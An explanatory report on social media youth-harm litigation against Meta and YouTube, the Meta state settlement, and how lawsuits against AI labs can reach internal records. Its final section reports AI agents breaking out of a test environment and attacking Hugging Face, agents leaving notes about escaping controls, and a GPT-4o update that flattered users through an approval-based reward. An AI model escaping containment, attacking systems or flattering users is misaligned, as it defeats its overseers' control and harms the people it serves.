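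Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in February. The defence focused on K.G.M.'s childhood, including alleged abuse at home and her father's departure when she was three. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*, the companies also cited medical records to argue that social media had played only a limited role in her treatment and that nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction.

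The jury had to answer the same questions about each company. Paraphrased from the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), they were:

1. Was the company careless in designing or running its app?
2. Was that carelessness a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Should the company have known that the app was likely to endanger minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Should it have known that users would not see the danger?
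5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company have given one?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming her?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions for both companies. Good Morning America reported that the vote was 10 to 2 every time. Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026) reports that the vote on damages was 9 to 3. One more dissenter would have blocked the award. The jury deliberated for nine days and at one point told the judge it was having trouble agreeing about one of the defendants.

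The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". K.G.M. had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than for ordinary liability. The finding allowed the jury to add $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million of it against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. In total, Meta's share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

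K.G.M. won on negligence and failure to warn, which is encouraging for families suing AI developers. None of the seven questions the jury answered was about a defective product, although Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as a finding that social media apps are defective products.

On June 9, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), she said that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that Google said YouTube would appeal too. The verdict could be overturned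 if the appeal judges doubt that jurors could judge the design of an endless feed separately from the posts in it.

### New Mexico's jury verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. In the first of the trial's two phases, a jury decided whether the company had misled people about the safety of its platforms, in breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act. After a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jurors took less than a day to find against Meta (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

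The jurors had to count the New Mexicans under 18 who used Instagram because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). They did not have to decide whether Instagram had made anyone ill. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

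About 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in March 2024, so the jury's number is equivalent to 38% of them. That number is necessarily rough, because nobody can know how many teenagers a proper warning would have kept away. The method of counting made the penalty large, and the total would probably have been far smaller if the jury had counted misleading statements. Courts hearing the state suits against OpenAI may also have to choose what to count.

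### Meta's own research

New Mexico's most damaging evidence was research that Meta had done on its own users. The court's decision cites these documents among others:

| Date | Document | What Meta's staff recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Internal report | Autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Study of inappropriate contact with children | 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
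| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals" presentation | Approval is a huge reward for teenagers; fewer notifications lead to less time on the app |
| October 2020 | Employee chat | The "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of connections between adults and minors that broke the rules |
| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" presentation | 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use |

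Former staff and outside experts explained such findings to the court. Arturo Bejar, a former senior engineering director at Meta, testified that a system good at connecting people with their interests would connect someone interested in little girls with little girls. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, said that Meta could have designed its recommendations to give more weight to safety, well-being or education. His testimony served much the same purpose as evidence of a safer alternative design in a product-liability case. Other testimony showed that Meta had encrypted chats by default despite internal warnings that this would make child predators harder to investigate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*.

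These documents are much better evidence of what Meta knew than of what Instagram did to teenagers. An employee calling a feature "addictive-like" is not a medical diagnosis, and the 2022 figure means that more than four in five teenage users showed no signs of problematic use. But a deception claim depends on how a company's public statements compare with what it knows privately, and Meta's statements differed widely from what it knew.

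Meta had regularly published reports on how much content broke its rules, but the judge found that these did not correct its misleading statements. Users had to go through several menus to reach the reports, and an expert testified that they measured Meta's ability to detect problems more than what teenagers experienced. AI developers also publish safety reports, and a state could challenge them on either ground.

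### The nuisance ruling

In the second phase, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. Meta tried to limit what he could order by comparing itself to a polluting factory. It argued that a court can make the factory stop its emissions and repair the damage, but should not close it or interfere with what it produces.

Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it to find Meta liable. He treated the platforms as the factory, their posts and advertisements as its output, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. Because the harm had spread to schools, hospitals and the police, he held that it interfered with public rights and was not just a collection of private injuries.

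The jury's verdict helped the state here because a court can treat conduct that breaks a statute as unreasonable under nuisance law, and the jury had found 75,000 breaches. A state suing an AI developer could likewise first win a claim that the developer falsely promised safety, then use that verdict to support a broader claim.

On August 6, Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, including $420 million for treatment, and to change some features for minors in New Mexico. Biedscheid shortened the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years because a longer one would have covered harms that did not yet exist, and reduced the payment further because other companies shared the blame.

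He rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because he concluded that the state was suing over the effects of Meta's own designs. The statute would have applied if the duty Meta allegedly broke had come from its role as a publisher of other people's posts.

Even so, Biedscheid refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms. He agreed that they contributed to problematic use, but said restricting them at Meta alone could hurt its ability to compete. He also thought an order might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, because these features control how users see posts.

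Meta can use this reasoning to challenge the rest of the judgment. If changing autoplay would interfere with publishing, making Meta pay for the effects of autoplay arguably does too. The state's best answer is that a payment leaves the company free to design its feed as it likes. The First Amendment part of Meta's argument would help an AI developer more than the Section 230 part.

### Does social media cause the harm?

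The mental health of New Mexico's teenagers has clearly worsened, with major depressive episodes more than doubling between 2013–14 and 2022–23. Social media spread over the same period, but a National Academies report noted that people have also blamed gun violence, climate change, poverty and isolation, among other things.

Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for the state, said that depression rises as teenagers spend more time on social media, that most studies following the same adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people in experiments feel less lonely and depressed when they cut back. The experiments matter most because they best separate the effect of social media from other differences between heavy and light users.

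Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, used a 2023 survey of students and earlier research to estimate the effect in New Mexico. He concluded that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He estimated that those whose concern he attributed to social media made up one in ten of all New Mexicans that age. Together, these figures imply that about half of the age group had at least one concern.

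Ward's percentages depend on the assumption that social media use came before depression. He adjusted for other factors in the survey, but it is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether teenagers became depressed because they used Instagram or used it because they were depressed. If many used it because they were depressed, his estimates would be too high.

Meta's experts, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together, including what clinicians and teachers had seen. He also noted that none of the three experts regularly treated patients. That is a weak reason to discount their testimony, because doctors who treat patients still can't see how those patients would have fared without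 social media.

But the judge did not need scientific certainty, because a civil plaintiff generally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. Under New Mexico law, a cause must be a significant link in producing the harm, but it need not be the only one. Biedscheid held that Meta was responsible even if New Mexico's children were already unusually vulnerable.

The evidence against Meta was thinner than the evidence against social media as a whole. In a 2024 Pew survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid gave weight to educators who said Instagram caused most of the trouble in their schools. He also relied on a California lead paint case, in which the court held each manufacturer liable for a nuisance it had helped create.

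The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether Instagram and YouTube were substantial factors in harming K.G.M., not whether they harm teenagers on average. A juror could believe that social media does most teenagers no harm and still conclude that it had harmed her. Families suing over chatbots can make the same kind of case and use chat logs as evidence.

### Cases that ended without a verdict

Many cases ended before a jury could decide them. A school district's bellwether case settled in May 2026, which left open whether a jury would make the companies pay a district's costs. A 15-year-old from Florida was due to go to trial in Los Angeles in July, but he settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without receiving any money from it (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Meta avoided the risk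 of a second verdict without getting a ruling in its favour. The plaintiff's lawyers cited the success of the wider litigation and his worries about a gruelling trial.

The companies' clearer successes came from judges. Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the claims about features, and the California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' suits. More trials have followed, and CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reports that the Los Angeles court began choosing jurors on October 28 for a case with two plaintiffs.

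The largest case was the states' federal suit against Meta in Oakland. Meta said in July that the states were demanding more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal over Section 230, along with its request to pause the trial during the appeal.

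The trial began on August 18. Less than two weeks later, Meta agreed to the $17 billion settlement, about 1.2% of the sum it said the states were demanding. The states gave up the chance of a larger verdict, but they got a consent judgment without waiting years for an appeal.

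## What must Meta now change, and who checks?

Meta must limit how long teenagers spend on Instagram and Facebook, lock them out overnight and get better at identifying which users are teenagers. An independent auditor, chosen jointly by the states and Meta and paid by Meta, will check most of this for five years. The auditor won't check whether Meta tells the public the truth about its safety features, although the states sued partly over deception.

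Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on August 26, 2026, the same day the state attorneys general and Meta asked her to. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), they said they had negotiated for more than two years. They also said that a consent judgment must be fair, reasonable and consistent with the law. Judges also consider whether its terms fall within the general scope of the complaint, so a state that wants an unusual term is safer if its complaint raised the subject.

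### Limits on teenagers' use

These are the main rules for users aged 13 to 17, as set out in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026):

| Feature | Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours in total across Meta's apps | Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6am | Messaging and settings |
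| Notifications at night | Off from 10pm to 7am | Urgent security notices |
| Notifications in school hours | Off from 8am to 3pm, Monday to Friday, August 15 to June 15 | Messages and security notices |
| Like counts | Hidden by default on everyone's posts | A parent can restore them |
| Home feed | Option of a chronological feed from accounts the teenager follows | The personalised feed can remain the default |
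| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Banned | Ordinary makeup and fantasy effects |

Only a parent who supervises the account can loosen the daily limit or the night block. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show them a notice after 15 minutes without a break.

The daily limit has large exceptions. A girl who has spent two hours on short clips can still watch a 25-minute video or message her friends all evening. Meta must not suggest either to her when she reaches the limit, but it now has a financial reason to produce and promote longer videos for teenagers. Opening a second account shouldn't give her more time, because Meta must count time across linked accounts and use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to find unlinked ones.

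The settlement goes a little further than Judge Biedscheid's order in New Mexico by making autoplay and the personalised feed optional. Meta must offer each new teenage user the chronological feed within ten days, repeat the offer every 90 days unless the user turns the reminders off, and present the two choices neutrally. A parent can also require autoplay to stay off.

In an interview in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that infinite scroll remains. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objects in the same piece that the settlement relies too much on parents. Her criticism is fair for the feed and autoplay terms, which have no effect until a teenager or parent acts. But the daily limit and night block protect children even if their parents have never opened the settings.

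The chronological feed and the interruptions are due by late December 2026, and the daily limit and night block by late February 2027.

### Finding the teenagers

These rules protect only users whom Meta identifies as teenagers, so a 16-year-old who passes as an adult gets no protection from them. By August 2027, Meta must use an age-assurance method, such as checking identity documents or estimating age from a face, on every user in the settling states. An accredited third party must test each method every year.

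The settlement sets a maximum share of real teenagers whom Meta may mistake for adults:

| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Built by Meta, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Built by Meta, within two years | 5% | 10% |

Suppose 100,000 people aged 16 and 17 use Instagram in one state. If Meta buys its age-checking method, it can treat up to 10,000 of them as adults and still meet the target. If it builds its own, the limit is 14,000 in the first year. Meta also gets a presumption of compliance if it properly uses a certified commercial method, which gives it another reason to buy one.

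Accounts that Meta has not assessed within 14 days get the teenage settings, whatever age the user stated. This prevents teenagers from avoiding the settings just by claiming to be older, but it also means that adults must accept an age check or keep the teenage settings.

Children under 13 should not have accounts. Meta must build a model to detect them, run it on all accounts within two years, and set its own target for how many it will remove. The auditor will tell the states whether the target is reasonable. If Meta misses the target, it must explain why in writing and describe how it will change the model.

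Critics worry about how the age checks affect privacy. Meta must queue data for deletion once it no longer needs the data to establish someone's age, and it may not use data on children under 13 for advertising. But it can keep some of the children's data to train and test its detection model. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* notes that the states gave up their child-privacy claims over the data this model needs. That concession is hard to avoid, since Meta can't train a model to recognize children under 13 without some data about them. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argues more broadly that the settlement does too little about the data practices behind the harm.

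### How the audit works

A committee of up to six attorneys general's offices, drawn from both parties, oversees the settlement for the states. The audit has these steps:

1. The committee and Meta jointly choose a qualified, independent auditor. They had until October 26, 2026, after which any disagreement goes to dispute resolution.
2. Within 90 days of the appointment, the auditor, the committee and Meta agree on a work plan that covers methods, measurements and costs. If they can't agree, the auditor sets a reasonable plan.
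3. The auditor examines Meta's systems, raw data, internal documents and messages, and can talk to its staff. Meta may withhold legally privileged material but must describe what it withheld and why.
4. The auditor can take concerns straight to the committee at any time, without going through Meta.
5. Within 30 days of the end of each reporting period, which lasts four quarters, the auditor gives Meta a draft report. Meta has 30 days to comment, and the final report follows 30 days later.
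6. If the report finds a material weakness, Meta has 30 days to write a corrective plan. It must get the auditor's approval and start work within 90 days.
7. The auditor publishes a summary of each final report, including any recommendations and whether Meta adopted them.

This is far more than the states could learn from outside. Discovery mostly shows what a company knew in the past, whereas the auditor will see current data and can ask an engineer what it means. Meta must also supply some measurements it might otherwise have avoided making, such as how well the interruptions work on teenagers who use its apps for more than 90 minutes a day.

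But the process is slow. If the first reporting period starts when the auditor's term does, the first final report will arrive around January 2028, almost a year after the main limits take effect. The auditor's job ends after five reports, but most of Meta's obligations last until August 2036, so the states will have to find violations themselves for the last few years.

The public will learn much less than the states. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. The published summaries leave out anything confidential or proprietary. A parent may therefore read that Meta fixed a weakness in its warnings about adult strangers but not learn how many strangers had contacted children.

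Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer who testified against the company, wants "effectiveness obligations" that depend on independent measurements of harm. The settlement has few of these. It sets numerical targets for age checks and for answering teenagers' reports of harmful content, 90% of which should get a decision within six hours, but it has no target for sleep, depression or unwanted sexual contact. If the interruptions fail to reduce heavy use, Meta can still comply by assessing them, considering changes and documenting why it made none. The failed tobacco deal of 1997 was tougher in this respect because it tied fines to youth smoking rates.

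### Claims about safety

The settlement bans false, misleading or deceptive statements about how well Meta's safety features for teenagers work. The ban applies only to statements Meta makes after August 27, 2026, when the settlement took effect, and the audit does not cover it.

Suppose Meta advertises in 2028 that its night block has greatly improved teenagers' sleep, although its own research found no improvement. The auditor might come across the research while checking the night block, but comparing it with the advertisement is not part of its job. To enforce the ban, a state that noticed the problem would need the consent of most of the six offices on the committee, and would then have to give Meta 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction.

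This gap is serious because the auditor will be better placed than anyone outside the company to make the kind of comparison that won New Mexico its jury verdict. A state that settles with an AI developer should ask for an auditor who checks the company's safety claims as well as its product.

Meta has announced a research foundation that the settlement does not require. Scientific American reports that the foundation will study teenagers' well-being online, and according to Meta's announcement it would receive data from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement or the judgment, so the states apparently have no order to enforce if Meta never sets it up.

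### What the states gave up

In return, the states released all known and unknown claims arising from the conduct they had alleged. They kept the right to bring criminal cases and most antitrust cases, and to pursue the investigations that Colorado's attorney general listed in a separate letter.

The release does not cover families or school districts, which have thousands of suits pending. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta was also trying to "stop the bleeding" from these suits and will fail. But Meta admits no wrongdoing in the settlement, and the parties agreed that other plaintiffs can't use the document as evidence against it. They also agreed that the settlement's terms do not set a standard of care for places outside it, so a family in Florida can't cite the two-hour limit as the legal minimum.

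The families may still benefit from the changes themselves. Experts told Bansal and Hendrix that other platforms will now find it harder to argue that strict safety measures are impossible. Plaintiffs with design-defect claims could point to the measures that Meta will soon have in place in 47 states.

### Compared with New Mexico

Fortune (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, calls the settlement weaker than the order his state won in court. He has a strong case on money. The judge's $567 million abatement fund and the jury's $375 million penalty total $942 million. New Jersey, with more than four times New Mexico's population, is guaranteed about $526 million over ten years.

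The limits on use are harder to compare. New Mexico's order caps accounts of users under 18 at 90 hours a month, an average of three hours a day, while the settlement's limit is two hours a day. The monthly cap would also let a teenager spend nine hours a day on the apps for ten days in a row. The settlement is stricter on hours alone, but its exceptions for messaging and long videos narrow the difference. Both the order and the settlement require Meta to check users' ages.

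The settlement's clearest advantage over New Mexico's court order is the auditor. According to Swift (2026), a reporter at the legal news service MLex, the state could not get comparable means of enforcement in its order. The settlement is also more secure, because Meta agreed to it and can hardly ask an appeals court to overturn it.

### How much Meta will pay

News reports have put the settlement at $12 billion, $17 billion and $18 billion. PPC Land worked out the total from the agreement's exhibits:

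| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed annual instalments | $11,657 million |
| Separate claims about sharing Facebook users' data with outsiders | $459 million |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $75 million |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12,191 million** |
| Ten contingent instalments | $5,024 million |
| **Maximum** | **$17,215 million** |

New Jersey announced a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, which matches these figures if it left out the $75 million for costs. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is guaranteed and $5.3 billion is contingent. The difference may be because Meta includes Texas, which News From The States reports negotiated its own settlement.

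Accounts of the settlement differ on the number of states because some include Texas. The agreement lists 51 settling jurisdictions: 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, gives the same total. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not on the list, but accounts that mention 48 states or 52 attorneys general add Texas. Only 29 states were plaintiffs in the federal case in Oakland, and no state receives its regular instalments until a court has entered that state's consent judgment.

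The agreement suggests uses for the money, such as crisis lines, after-school programmes and grants to school districts. In California, the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of the state's share, which is earmarked for preventing or treating harm to young people. After the tobacco settlement, most states spent the money on other things, so California's spending will need to be checked against the earmark.

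Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, did not join the settlement because he thought it was too lenient. The Free Speech Center quotes him calling the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sees the settlement as proof that the threat of large payouts works.

### The payment that depends on competitors

Meta owes the contingent $5 billion only if its competitors accept similar rules. The agreement names three competitors: Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta owes a state its share of the contingent money only if two conditions are met.

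First, all three competitors must adopt the stricter time limits described below, equivalent age checks, and at least five years of independent audits. A company can do this by signing a binding commitment with the state, becoming subject to a law that requires it, or adopting the rules voluntarily and having an auditor certify them.

Second, each competitor with annual profits above $10 billion must owe the state at least as much as Meta's contingent share. California's share is about $662 million, so each such competitor would have to owe California at least that much before Meta owed its share. The states can also meet this condition as a group. Calvert (2026) writes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that, in practice, Google and TikTok would each have to pay about $5.3 billion.

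If the competitors accept the rules, Meta's own time limits become stricter. The daily limit falls to one hour per app and two hours in total, and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am. These limits can last until 2036. Otherwise, Meta's time limits expire after five years, and Meta keeps the contingent payment for any state that never meets the conditions for it.

The Juul settlements did not solve the problem of young people moving to a competitor, and this arrangement is a response to it. Unlike the tobacco formula, which protected the companies that signed, Meta's settlement gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue companies outside the settlement. It also deters the states from offering a competitor an easier deal, because Meta would then be entitled to similar terms.

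Meta's incentives are mixed. It published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, and it would benefit if they lost as much of teenagers' time as it did. But if the letter succeeded, Meta would owe $5 billion and face several more years of restrictions. The letter left out Snap, although the stricter limits can't take effect without Snap.

Calvert, a media-law scholar, reports that some critics call the settlement "regulatory capture via litigation" because, in their view, Meta and the states wrote rules for an industry without its other members. Critics also say that a legislature could not have imposed some of the changes without violating the First Amendment. Their stronger argument is about money, because attorneys general now have a large financial interest in making Meta's competitors accept terms that Meta negotiated.

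Still, the settlement doesn't bind TikTok, YouTube or Snap. Each can refuse the terms and defend itself in court, and Calvert describes them as an "off-ramp" from future suits. The First Amendment objection is also less certain than the critics suggest. On August 5, in a case about a California law, a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech.

### Why chatbots don't count

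The settlement also adds a new platform to the list if, for four months in a row, at least 5 million American teenagers use it each month, for an average of at least 30 minutes a day. The platform must also compete for the same leisure time and let people share videos and images. Until a platform that qualifies adopts equivalent rules, the conditions for Meta's stricter limits are not met.

The definition excludes products whose primary function is messaging, video editing, virtual reality, gaming or AI chatbots. A companion chatbot that 10 million teenagers used for three hours a day would therefore not affect the settlement. If teenagers respond to the two-hour limit by talking to chatbots instead, the states would collect no contingent payment for bringing the chatbot companies under similar rules.

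The exclusion does not protect AI developers from lawsuits. Nine of the eleven states that have sued OpenAI over harm to minors had signed Meta's settlement weeks earlier, and the other two are Florida and Texas. King told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy", as social media companies had. The first eight-state group sued OpenAI seven weeks later.

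## What can lawsuits bring to light from inside an AI lab?

A youth-harm lawsuit can force an AI lab to hand over most of its records relevant to how a chatbot treated a child, including safety tests, staff warnings, engagement figures and executives' messages. The lab will rarely have to hand over a model's weights or its tests for unrelated dangers. The plaintiff's lawyers may be the only outsiders who read the records, because most records stay confidential unless the case goes to trial.

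### The rules of discovery

In federal court, a party can demand any material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. A court judges proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026). Most of the chatbot suits are in state courts, which have their own, often similar, rules.

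Families have an advantage in access to evidence. The parents in the earlier hypothetical have their daughter's phone and her conversations about starving herself, while the company has the rest of the evidence.

Which internal records are relevant depends on what the parents claim. Parents who claim only that the company failed to check their child's age have little reason to ask how it trained the model, but the training becomes central if they claim that the model's flattery was a design defect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o to endorse users' harmful and delusional statements, and withdrew it four days later. According to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, OpenAI traced the problem to a training reward based on users' approval. A reward is the score that a model learns to maximize in training. A family that blames flattery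 for a death can reasonably ask who chose the reward and what the tests showed before release.

A design or negligence claim about a chatbot's behaviour could plausibly reach these records:

| Material | What it could help prove | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test results | How often the model failed in conversations about self-harm | The tests concerned another version |
| Launch approvals | Who allowed the release, and on what evidence | They contain legal advice |
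| Staff warnings | The company knew of the danger | The warnings concerned a different danger |
| Engagement metrics | The company valued long conversations | Commercial secrecy |
| Classifier thresholds | How sure the system had to be before it stepped in | Users could learn to evade the safeguards |
| Training rewards | Flattery resulted from a choice | Trade secrets |
| Other users' chat logs | The girl's case was not a freak event | Privacy |
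| Depositions of executives | Who made the final decision | A junior employee knows the same facts |

A classifier is a program that scores conversations for danger, and the threshold is the score at which it acts. Suppose the company raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 because users had complained about interruptions. A memo recording that decision would be nearly ideal evidence for the parents, since it would show that a safer setting was feasible and why the company gave it up.

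Attorney-client privilege lets a lab withhold some records from plaintiffs. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so an engineer can't hide a test result by copying a lawyer into the email. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, authors and newspapers want the company's messages with its lawyers about deleting pirated data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein thought privilege might cover the messages, but said OpenAI's changes of position were "not a good look".

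A company usually has to hand over trade secrets if they matter enough to the case, but the judge uses a protective order to limit who can see them. The strictest orders restrict material to "attorneys' eyes only", so lawyers for the parents suing could read the company's tests but not show them to the parents.

### Weights, source code and unrelated tests

The closest ruling on a model's inner workings comes from an antitrust case. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's integration into the iPhone. They demanded OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated xAI's chatbot, Grok, as well. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray denied the request in January 2026 because he found the code irrelevant to their claims. He added that a party seeking something so sensitive must first try to get the information in other ways.

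A judge would probably treat weights similarly. Jurors can't read them, and the parents' experts could learn more by sending the model thousands of test messages under supervision. That would require the company to keep the version the girl used. OpenAI retired several variants of GPT-4o in February 2026, so a plaintiff may need a court order to preserve old weights, even if the weights never leave the company.

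Tests for unrelated dangers are usually irrelevant too. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has no bearing on why it praised a girl for starving herself. Her parents might still ask how many people worked on each kind of test, to show that the company could have tested better for self-harm. A judge could allow that question without making the company disclose any results about weapons.

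A state can widen the inquiry by writing a broader complaint. Florida says OpenAI's promises of safety were false. According to PPC Land (2026), the state alleges that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to about a week to launch the model a day before a Google announcement. Florida also cites the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for severe dangers. If the court lets the claim about false promises proceed, Florida can argue that the whole launch review is relevant, including tests that have nothing to do with children.

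In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. All eight states that sued in October raised the risk of such agents, but Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa included a separate claim about how OpenAI tests them. That claim gives Iowa a direct reason to demand containment records, even though its case began largely as a complaint about children.

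### Subpoenas before a lawsuit

When an attorney general investigates before suing, there is no complaint yet to limit what the office can ask. Its subpoenas must still relate to a possible violation of a law it enforces, but consumer-protection law is broad.

On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* puts the coalition behind it at 42 states. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of its subjects:

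- advertising;
- user engagement and retention;
- consumer and health data;
- activities related to minors and seniors;
- deep learning models;
- model sycophancy;
- company policies.

The reported list of requested documents puts sycophancy beside engagement, which suggests the states want to know whether OpenAI tolerated flattery because it kept people talking. "Deep learning models" and "company policies" could cover almost anything. But the list came from people familiar with the matter, and Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that OpenAI did not identify the states or give details of the documents they wanted. The company said it would engage constructively with the attorneys general.

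A later subpoena is public and much more specific. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests under the state's deceptive-trade-practices law about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's testing. Alabama wants all materials on the unreleased model involved, every policy for keeping evaluations safe, and any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves about escaping the company's controls. It also wants the names of all employees who have raised concerns about the safety or security of model testing, and the related documents. A family suing over a chatbot's conversations with a child would have almost no chance of getting most of this.

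Three weeks earlier, Alabama and 14 other states had told OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material. In their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), they warned that a court could punish the company for losing evidence and demanded that it not retaliate against whistleblowers. The warning matters because a company can't produce test records it has deleted.

OpenAI's dealings with California show how a company can resist a subpoena. California disclosed its own subpoena over the hacking on October 1, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, and sued about six weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An attorney general can ask a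 judge to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and the company can contest the subpoena's scope.

California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state included that number in its complaint, which is public.

### The ChatGPT logs

The largest known disclosure from OpenAI's files came in copyright litigation. The New York Times, other newspapers and authors allege that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on their work without permission. They wanted a sample of 20 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

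OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein upheld her order in January. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) explains that the other conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. A company can therefore widen discovery through its own defence. If OpenAI repeats its figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in court, the states will have a good reason to ask for the conversations they are based on.

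A random sample of 20 million conversations would be very useful to the states. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of the conversations came from minors and that one in 500 of those concerned self-harm. The states would then have 2,000 conversations to study. If the safeguards failed in 200 of them, the states could estimate a failure rate of 10%, give or take about 1.3 percentage points. OpenAI would have to label the logs by age group, because removing personal details could also remove the only sign that a user was a child.

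In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copying copyrighted books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered it to hand over parts of the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. Records from before and after a safeguard are especially valuable because comparing them can show how much harm the safeguard prevents. Families could ask for records from before and after OpenAI changed its protections for teenagers.

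Wang also criticized the witness OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf. In an order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), she found that he was not properly prepared and that his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. Questioning a company's witness reveals less if the witness doesn't know what the company knows.

### Musk v. OpenAI

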